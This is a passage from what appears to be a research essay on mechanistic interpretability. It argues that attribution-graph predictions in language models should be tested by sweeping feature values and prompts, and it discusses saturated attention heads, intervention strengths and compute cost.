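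A saturated head would produce a sharper boundary. In the example with $b$, lowering the feature from 1 to 0.7 leaves more than 98 percent of the attention on key 1, so the graph is nearly accurate in showing no effect from $b$. As the feature drops from 0.61 to 0.39, that weight falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Testing in steps of 0.1 would reveal this switch, but comparing only 1 and 0.7 would miss it.

Birardi and Paulo have tried something close to the last step. They varied the strength of their interventions and repeatedly divided the interval where the output changed most abruptly. Successful swaps clustered around multipliers of 2.4 and 6.9, and higher values sometimes disrupted the text. But they were looking for a strength that worked, and they did not rebuild the graph as the strength changed. Luger and colleagues varied the prompt by putting each year into the same sentence, and found that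 a head's attention dropped after 1986. Franco and colleagues rebuilt the circuit for every prompt and compared the circuits' contents, but they did not use one prompt's circuit to predict the output on another prompt.

The computing time looks manageable. At the speeds Hanna and Ameisen report, 100 graphs for a 14-billion-parameter model would take two or three hours. A harder problem is that each series of steps tests only one direction of change. A graph's prediction may hold for every change of year but fail when someone rewords the sentence. Researchers could supplement the test by drawing prompts at random from a defined set and reporting how often the prediction holds. Menck and colleagues similarly sampled starting states to estimate the size of a basin.
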